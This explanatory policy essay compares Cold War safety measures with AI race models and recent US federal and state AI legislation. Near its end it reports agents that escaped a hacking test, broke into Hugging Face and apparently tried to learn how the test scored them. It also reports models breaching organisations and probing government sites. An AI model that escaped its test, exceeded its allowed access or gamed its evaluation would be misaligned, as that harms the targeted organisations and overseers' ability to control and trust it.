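The United States also put locks on its own nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. To deter a Soviet attack, it had sent many weapons to Europe, including bombs for its allies' aircraft. In December 1960, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy visited some bases and found that a single American sentry with a rifle might be all that stood between an allied pilot and a nuclear bomb. Engineers had been working on a lock that would prevent anyone without a code from arming a weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks, later called permissive action links, for weapons in Europe.

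No accident or public campaign forced President Kennedy to order locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States had placed the weapons in exposed positions because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and American leaders feared losing control of them. The locks protected the public, but they also strengthened the president's authority over soldiers and allies, which made them easy for a president to support. Some commanders worried that a lock might stop them firing in time. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the launch codes for American Minuteman missiles were all zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies. Officials described the European locks publicly in 1962, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

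Later exchanges followed scares or better relations. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 because slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they agreed to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and to warn each other about certain incidents. Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents in 2026. These arrangements help governments manage emergencies, but citizens cannot enforce them.

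The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated more on reactors after one at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials had concealed a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad, so operators elsewhere did not learn enough from it. In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account of Chernobyl, though they put too much of the blame on the operators and too little on the design. In April 1988 the two countries signed an agreement to work together on reactor safety. The accident gave them a reason to cooperate, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's new openness made it possible.

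### Deadlines in the space race

On 24 October 1960 a Soviet missile caught fire on its launch pad in Kazakhstan and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces. Estimates of the death toll range from about 75 to more than 120. The missile was a new weapon from the same hurried programme as Soviet spacecraft. Officials wanted to launch it before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. When it developed faults, technicians repaired it without draining the fuel, and an engine in the second stage ignited above them.

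An inquiry led by Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, found faults in the control system and blamed the managers for overconfidence and for letting too many people stay near the rocket. Engineers changed the system, and the next launch came just over three months later. The government told the public that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

The Americans had a deadline too, because Kennedy had promised to land a man on the Moon before 1970. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of the first crewed Apollo spacecraft. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. A review board appointed by NASA, the US space agency, criticised the spacecraft's design and workmanship and said the Apollo team had neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". The board said less about the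 schedule, but the flight director Gene Kranz later recalled telling his staff that they had been too eager to keep to it.

A Soviet trainee cosmonaut died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, and the Soviet government kept the accident secret until 1986. American engineers might have been more careful if they had known about it, though they had already seen similar fires in their own laboratories.

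NASA stopped crewed Apollo flights for about 21 months. It removed much of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened in seconds and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the ground. Congress created a permanent safety panel, which could advise NASA but not overrule it. The Americans still reached the Moon in July 1969. The delay probably harmed the programme less than another fire would have, since a second disaster might have ended it.

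### When the rules came

Governments introduced safety measures at every stage of these races, but they did not give outsiders equal power to enforce them.

| Measure | Date | What prompted it | State of the rivalry | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower iodine emissions at Hanford | 1947–49 | A safety review after the war | Cold War beginning | The Atomic Energy Commission, over its own plant |
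| Public hearings on reactor licences | 1957 | The Lake Erie dispute | Intense | Courts |
| Tighter radiation limits | 1961 | Alarm over fallout | Intense | The Commission, over licensed companies |
| Locks on weapons in Europe | 1962 | Fear of unauthorised use | Intense | The president, over the armed forces |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Fallout and the Cuban crisis | Beginning to ease | Each rival, by resuming tests |
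| Apollo redesign | 1967–68 | A fatal fire | Intense in space | NASA |
| Separate reactor regulator | 1974–75 | Domestic distrust and an oil crisis | Eased | The new regulator and the courts |
| Outside control of waste at weapons plants | 1984–92 | Lawsuits, disclosures and Chernobyl | Tense, then ending | Courts and state governments |
| Radiation compensation | 1990 | Failed lawsuits and released documents | Ending | Claimants, under a statute |

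During the most intense years of the two races, governments acted fairly quickly when a danger threatened their control of a weapon or the success of a programme. Kennedy did not want an ally to draw him into a war, and NASA needed a spacecraft that would not catch fire to reach the Moon. The people living near Hanford and Mayak could do much less to disrupt the weapons programmes, and for decades most of them did not know enough about the danger to complain.

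The timing does not show that easing the rivalry was enough to protect them. The 1984 ruling on Oak Ridge came when relations with Moscow were very poor, and the court applied an environmental law that Congress had passed for other reasons. Relations were much better in the early 1970s, but the weapons plants still regulated themselves then.

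## Does a race between states leave room for safety rules?

In the race for plutonium, the country that was behind took the greater risks. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races to work out when competitors neglect safety and how many precautions they can take while still competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early model of an AI race, and later researchers have built on it.

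### A model of corner-cutting

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e is their enmity towards the winner. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

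Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while staying in front, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 when e = 1, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and 0.6 when e = 0.5, which leaves a 40 per cent chance. Nobody can measure a real country's lead or enmity on these scales, so the numbers matter less than the pattern that safety rises with the lead and falls with enmity.

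Armstrong and colleagues did not consider laws, but their formula implies a limit on what a law can do. The leading country can set a legal minimum level of precaution for its own developers and keep first place only if the minimum is no higher than Δ/e. If each country had one developer, a minimum below that level would change nothing, because the leader would already be at least that careful. But the United States has several leading developers, and under the same formula two equally capable rivals with any enmity between them take no precautions. A law could bring them all up to Δ/e without letting the other country overtake them.

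The limit rises if the laggard also has a legal minimum. If that minimum is a safety level m, the leader can go up to m + Δ and still win.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Highest minimum the leader can set alone | Highest minimum if the rival enforces 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When the lead is small, a rival's rules matter far more than the lead does. Washington and Beijing therefore each have a selfish reason to want strict AI rules in the other's country.

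A country might even do better by giving up first place. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it. If it had instead required its developers by law to be completely safe, the laggard could have won with a safety level of almost 0.9, which would be worth about 0.45 to the country that gave way. But if the laggard expects the leader to repeal the law partway through the race, it will cut corners as before. Giving up the lead also gains the country nothing at e = 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

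### Luck, information and laggards

Information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues let chance give each team a capability between 0 and µ (mu), so a large µ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 3, the chance of disaster under their formulas is about 30 per cent if everyone's capability is public, about 15 per cent if each team knows only its own, and zero if teams don't know any capabilities, including their own. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too.

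Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. With µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from 50 to 80 per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

The 2013 model leaves out luck, so the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a measure of how reliably the better performer wins. A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins about 57 per cent of the time when this measure is 1, and about 95 per cent of the time when it is 10. The model reproduces the formula Δ/e only when luck plays no part.

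Races are usually safer when luck matters more, because cutting corners then does less to improve the chance of winning. Luck also affects whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In one illustration, public knowledge is more dangerous when the measure is above about 6 and safer below that.

They think races become more decisive as researchers get closer to the goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work accurately, and they spent far more on speed. They went ahead with the first test in 1945 although Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But physicists had calculated that ignition was very unlikely, so the test is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems.

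Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This seems closer to AI than a race with only one dangerous system, since both countries already use the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do. If so, a democracy lowers its safety standards when it races against an autocracy.

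The laggard's position matters more in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where states can use a technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning, or if it is more capable but the rivalry is only moderate. A fairly capable laggard in a bitter rivalry uses the technology at once despite the risk. China could be such a laggard if its leaders fear American dominance enough. The danger to both sides falls if such a laggard catches up, so a close race can be safer than a clear lead, the opposite of what Δ/e implies.

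A leading state can keep a laggard from gambling by offering it benefits in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard stays out of one technology and the leader shares discoveries in others. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the prize for winning is large, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

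Competitors may also hold back because they expect to face each other again. In 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, but in September 2026 he called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) tests whether repeated competition can lead to restraint, using a model of two firms that repeatedly choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of that research, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all make restraint easier to sustain. But even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing can be an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

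Secrecy is less helpful in a repeated contest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Competitors may be safer knowing less if they have no bargain, but to keep a bargain they need to see whether the other side is keeping it.

### Do leads last?

Abiri challenges the case for deregulation on roughly the points where these models need evidence. He says that case depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that winning the race makes a country more secure.

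His evidence that leads don't last comes mainly from comparisons of American and Chinese models. On a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a widely used knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. But methods still spread through published models, job changes and theft.

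Supporters of the race reply that the newest systems need very expensive data centres, that export controls keep the best chips from China, and that customers find it costly to switch once an AI model is built into their software. The narrow gaps may also partly reflect tests that had become too easy for the strongest models. In spring 2026, the US Commerce Department still put the American lead at about eight months. A lead of that length could become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Abiri accepts that giving up regulation might be rational if being a year ahead brought decisive benefits.

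Abiri's evidence doesn't by itself show that safety rules would be easier to adopt. In the formula Δ/e, a smaller lead leaves less room for them. But if nobody can stay ahead for long, coming second also matters less, which lowers e. If the lead falls from 0.3 to 0.15 while e falls from 1 to 0.5, the room for safety stays at 0.3. Abiri's argument therefore depends on governments believing that losing would be temporary, and many American officials talk as if it would be permanent.

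### How much do rules slow developers?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it reduced capability by k units, the leader's limit would be Δ/(ke), so halving k would double the room for safety. Designing a rule to sacrifice less capability could therefore matter as much as the size of the lead.

Abiri takes much of his evidence on how far regulation delays firms from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under its supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a reform in 1992 to about 9.9 months later. But these examples compare faster regulation with slower regulation, so they are a poor guide to the delay from introducing an approval process in an industry that had none. A review of 9.9 months would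 also be longer than an eight-month lead.

China offers a closer comparison. The technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri cites the delay to show that Chinese developers face real rules, but a delay that long would also use up three-quarters of an eight-month lead. Once the paperwork was standardised, most of the leading Chinese models passed the assessment within weeks, and Sheehan thinks China's rules did not dramatically slow innovation. However, Beijing had dropped some of the strictest requirements from its 2023 draft, so this record does not show how much those requirements would have slowed developers.

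American banking provides the best evidence for the other side. According to Abiri, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. AI rules with high fixed costs could similarly favour the largest developers. That is a good reason to exempt small firms or keep the paperwork simple, but a weak reason to exempt the few companies that build the most capable models.

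Some protections would hardly slow AI developers. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and they do most of the work. Abiri counts this screening among the safeguards that deregulation puts at risk. Testing a model before release, however, does take AI developers time.

### Does winning make a country safer?

The argument for speed is strongest if a rival will build dangerous AI anyway. A country that slows down then faces the same danger from abroad, with less power to respond. Supporters can also cite the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who argued that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. And if one competitor really is more careful, its victory may make the world safer.

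Each competitor can believe that it is the most careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that founders of AI companies have justified speeding up by claiming to be better at safety than their rivals. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google. At most one competitor can be the most careful, and the race may make even that one careless.

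Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less secure because it removes protections against the country's own technology. He worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, then AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Building such systems first would not protect a country from them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the United States could lose a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or provoke a war that might become nuclear.

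It also says that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of such a race. Chinese leaders do talk about competition, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to seize "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. But a government can want to lead an industry without racing towards superintelligence. If Washington is wrong about Beijing's aims, it may be giving up safety to beat a rival that has a different goal. Washington misjudged a rival in the 1950s, when the Air Force thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

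### Safety in parallel

A country may want safety rules even if its rival has none. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or hold back completely. Holding back does not guarantee defeat, because luck partly decides who wins.

Suppose the two countries are equally capable. If both hold back or both race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A country that wins by racing causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time, which matches the safety level the paper assumes for racers. W measures how bad a rival's safe victory is, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. If a country that races while its rival holds back has a 60 per cent chance of winning, holding back against a racing rival is worth 0.91 − 0.51W, while racing too is worth 0.85 − 0.425W. Holding back is better if W is below about 0.71. The same calculation for the other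 cases gives these ranges.

| W, if racing alone wins 60% of the time | W, if racing alone wins 70% of the time | What each country prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.71 | Below 0.26 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |
| 0.71 to 0.90 | 0.26 to 0.53 | Hold back only if the rival does |
| Above 0.90 | Above 0.53 | Race, whatever the rival does |

The result depends heavily on how much racing helps. Abiri's arguments imply that speed gains little and that losing is not permanent. If they are correct, the powers are nearer the top row. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world permanently would put the powers in the bottom row. A treaty would help most in the middle row, where each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

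Sheehan thinks the two governments can act without that trust. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each would keep developing the technology while reducing its risks, because it considers this essential to its own security whatever the other does. They would share some warnings about new threats and some methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or escaping human control. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

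Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn that such sharing may not reduce risk. When a technology becomes somewhat safer, states may start using a powerful version they had avoided, which can cancel out the improvement. The danger is smaller if both countries are going to release their most powerful models anyway.

Sheehan also wants regular talks, so that each side knows what the other is doing about safety. He expects that without them, leaders in both countries will assume the other has abandoned safety to win. American officials could not take a Chinese promise to test for a risk on trust, but they could often tell from detailed discussion whether their counterparts had thought seriously about that risk. He opposes trading Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls, because he thinks a government that adopts safety measures as a reluctant concession will not carry them out properly.

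National self-interest protects against some dangers better than others. A government has good reason to stop its own companies from releasing a model that could disable its power grid. It has less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect foreigners, and self-interest gives it no reason to make its rules hard to repeal. If a state would adopt a rule regardless of what its rival did, rivalry can't be the main cause of the rule. Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

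## Has rivalry with China produced binding AI safety law in the United States?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to guard against catastrophic accidents or misuse, though California, New York and Illinois had. American politicians often mention China when they talk about AI, and in Washington they have mostly done so to argue for fewer rules.

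Congress did pass one narrower safety rule. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list the law firm updated in June, has one entry under enacted legislation, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* of May 2025. The Act requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a complaint. Its supporters talked about the victims, many of them schoolgirls, and hardly mentioned China.

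### Orders and promises from the White House

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from an earlier rivalry, to require frontier developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including the results of their safety tests. Congress had passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards defence. Biden imposed the requirement by executive order, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to undo earlier measures that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". His order did not name China and required nothing of developers.

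House Republicans then tried to ban state AI laws for ten years. The ban would have bound the states, not developers. It was an extreme form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because it included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House vote in May 2025 is poor evidence that the argument about China persuaded anyone, because the ban was a short passage in a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

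The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That count exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the ban, voted with the majority once he had lost. Senators had heard the warning about China many times by then, but Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was more worried that the ban would weaken her state's protections for children and musicians.

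Later that month the White House published an AI action plan, *Winning the Race*. It named China as a rival for influence over international standards and proposed that government researchers check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. Most of its roughly 90 proposals were for federal agencies. Some concerned safety, such as testing frontier models for national security risks, but the plan did not legally bind developers. One proposal could become enforceable as a funding condition, because it would require laboratories that take federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

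In November 2025, Trump again asked Congress to ban state AI laws. Republican leaders considered putting the ban in the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. Trump had warned that China would catch up, but he also complained about "DEI ideology" in AI models and the threat to investment, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

On 11 December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge them in court, and said states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The privacy lawyer Alan Butler argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order binds federal officials, and a state can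 keep its law if it is willing to defend it in court and perhaps lose some federal money.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both challenged the original act in court, but no court had ruled yet. The federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had disliked the act even when he signed it.

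The White House described all this as a way to beat China, but fear of China was evidently not its only motive. That same December, it agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

In March 2026 the administration sent Congress an outline for a national AI law. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes an outline that included some protections for children but opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI. The outline also asked Congress to stop states from acting against the country's "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". The proposal would have turned rivalry with China from an argument made in speeches into a legal reason to set aside a state's law.

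The administration took a small step towards safety on 2 June, when Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to new models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary, so a company can decline and release its model anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the White House had scaled the order back from a stricter version.

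In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and repeated that "whoever wins AI wins", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed "some guardrails" but also did not want the country to lose its lead.

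On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord left regulation possible, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The Czech technology site SMARTmania points out in *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc* that the accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks it.

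### Trump's condition for guardrails

Trump gave his clearest statement on AI regulation in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat on 6 November, three days after his party lost both houses of Congress. Asked whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety, he answered "absolutely" (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). He said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he added that the United States was "leading number one" and that China had no guardrails.

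The claim about China is wrong, since Chinese companies have to register and test their models. The error matters because Trump's condition is about the American position relative to China. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can adopt stricter rules when its rival has rules too, so a president who knew more about Chinese regulation would have less reason to resist American regulation. Douthat objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump replied that whatever Xi says is law there.

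Trump also told Douthat that the Justice Department was already managing the risk. He described a call in which officials told someone at a big AI company to get ready for prison, after which the man "completely changed" everything. Nobody has confirmed the story publicly. Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports that in September he had given Fox News another example, his administration's decision to bar Anthropic from government contracts, which a federal judge had ruled illegal. Such threats may well frighten a company, but they depend on what the president wants at the time and give the public nothing to enforce.

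### The state laws

California's first attempt at a binding AI safety law failed in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

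SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers must also report on each new model before releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who report safety concerns.

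Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety plan and can change it as long as it publishes the new version, with reasons, within 30 days. The law therefore requires companies to keep their promises but leaves them much freedom over what to promise. Leading developers had already made similar promises voluntarily at a 2024 summit in Seoul. SB 53 added a penalty, but a fine of $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

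New York's legislature passed a harsher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, just over a week after Trump's order against state laws, but only once legislators had agreed to reduce the fines and bring the bill close to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress |
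|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not passed |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Set in the detailed rules |
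| Highest ordinary fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as closely related frontier safety statutes.

A second California proposal, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would let state-licensed private bodies certify AI developers that met the bodies' safety standards. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm. Participation was voluntary, so the bill imposed no duty on developers. Trahan's office did not name SB 813 among the state statutes that her federal bill would displace, but her bill uses similar private inspectors.

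Newsom and Hochul both said they signed to protect the public without damaging an industry important to their states, and because the federal government had not acted. Neither presented the law as a response to China.

### Was China the reason?

The differences between SB 1047 and SB 53 explain well enough why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second, without any influence from rivalry with China. SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest, and Anthropic endorsed it. The timing of the state laws is also consistent with rivalry having played a part, but this is weak evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025, between the veto and the signature, that alarmed American politicians and investors.

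Comparing the states with Washington gives a rough test of whether rivalry produces safety rules, because a president, unlike a governor of Illinois, has to answer for America's position against China. If rivalry did produce them, we would expect the federal government to have led. Instead, three states passed binding laws while the federal government dropped the main duty it had imposed. This is some evidence against the claim, though party may explain the difference better than rivalry does. Democrats governed all three states, and Biden, also a Democrat, had imposed duties on developers while he was responsible for the competition with China.

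It is just as hard to show that rivalry prevented a federal law. Trump uses China as his main argument, but according to the Associated Press he also sees AI as driving the American stock market. Companies that would have to pay for audits also talk about China. When those making the argument faced organised opposition in the Senate, they lost badly.

Public opinion does not seem to have held Congress back. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Neither result shows what people think when reminded of China.

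In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation that promotes American technological leadership, asked people to choose between keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. About 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute that mentioned the race more directly, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the institute campaigns for regulation, and the poll described the careful approach as one that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China could have chosen caution for that reason.

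A poll of this kind cannot show whether the argument changes minds, because everyone hears the same question. In a 2018 experiment for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave randomly chosen groups different messages about a US-China AI arms race. People who read about the dangers of such a race agreed more with cooperating with China than with spending more on military AI. This suggests that opinion depends partly on what people read about the rivalry. But Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about safety rules for American companies, and few Americans had used a capable AI system in 2018.

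### A bill and a summer of intrusions

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans, let independent auditors in every six months and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Both the audits and the ban on state rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

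Supporters of the draft Great American AI Act cited China mainly to defend its second part, the preemption of state laws. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork" of state laws, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The case for the draft's audits did not depend on China.

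Five weeks later, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own and had escaped from a test of their hacking skills (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them.

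On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Houchin now gave a different reason for supporting it. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Trahan's office, she said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Obernolte also said the bill would keep the United States in the lead, though he may have had its clear rules for developers in mind as much as its safety duties. Trahan treated competition as a limit on regulation and promised that the bill would not slow American innovation. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and did not mention competitors.

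The June draft already covered AI systems that carry out cyberattacks or act without human oversight, so the intrusion cannot have given the sponsors the idea, though it may have made them bolder. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, whom the Office of Rep. Trahan quoted in support of the bill, said the revision had "new teeth" and that the sponsors had been watching the same news as everyone else. He also said it showed seven weeks of actual work, so at least some of the changes must have come from comments on the draft. The lobby group Public Knowledge, for example, objected to the draft's treatment of state law in June but backed the bill in July. In a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, Trahan welcomed that support and said Congress had to act "before the next major incident".

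On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported, and in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that members of Congress have proposed, including an AI Kill Switch Act, a Stop Rogue AI Act and an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. The law firm expected the next Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity because of the breaches.

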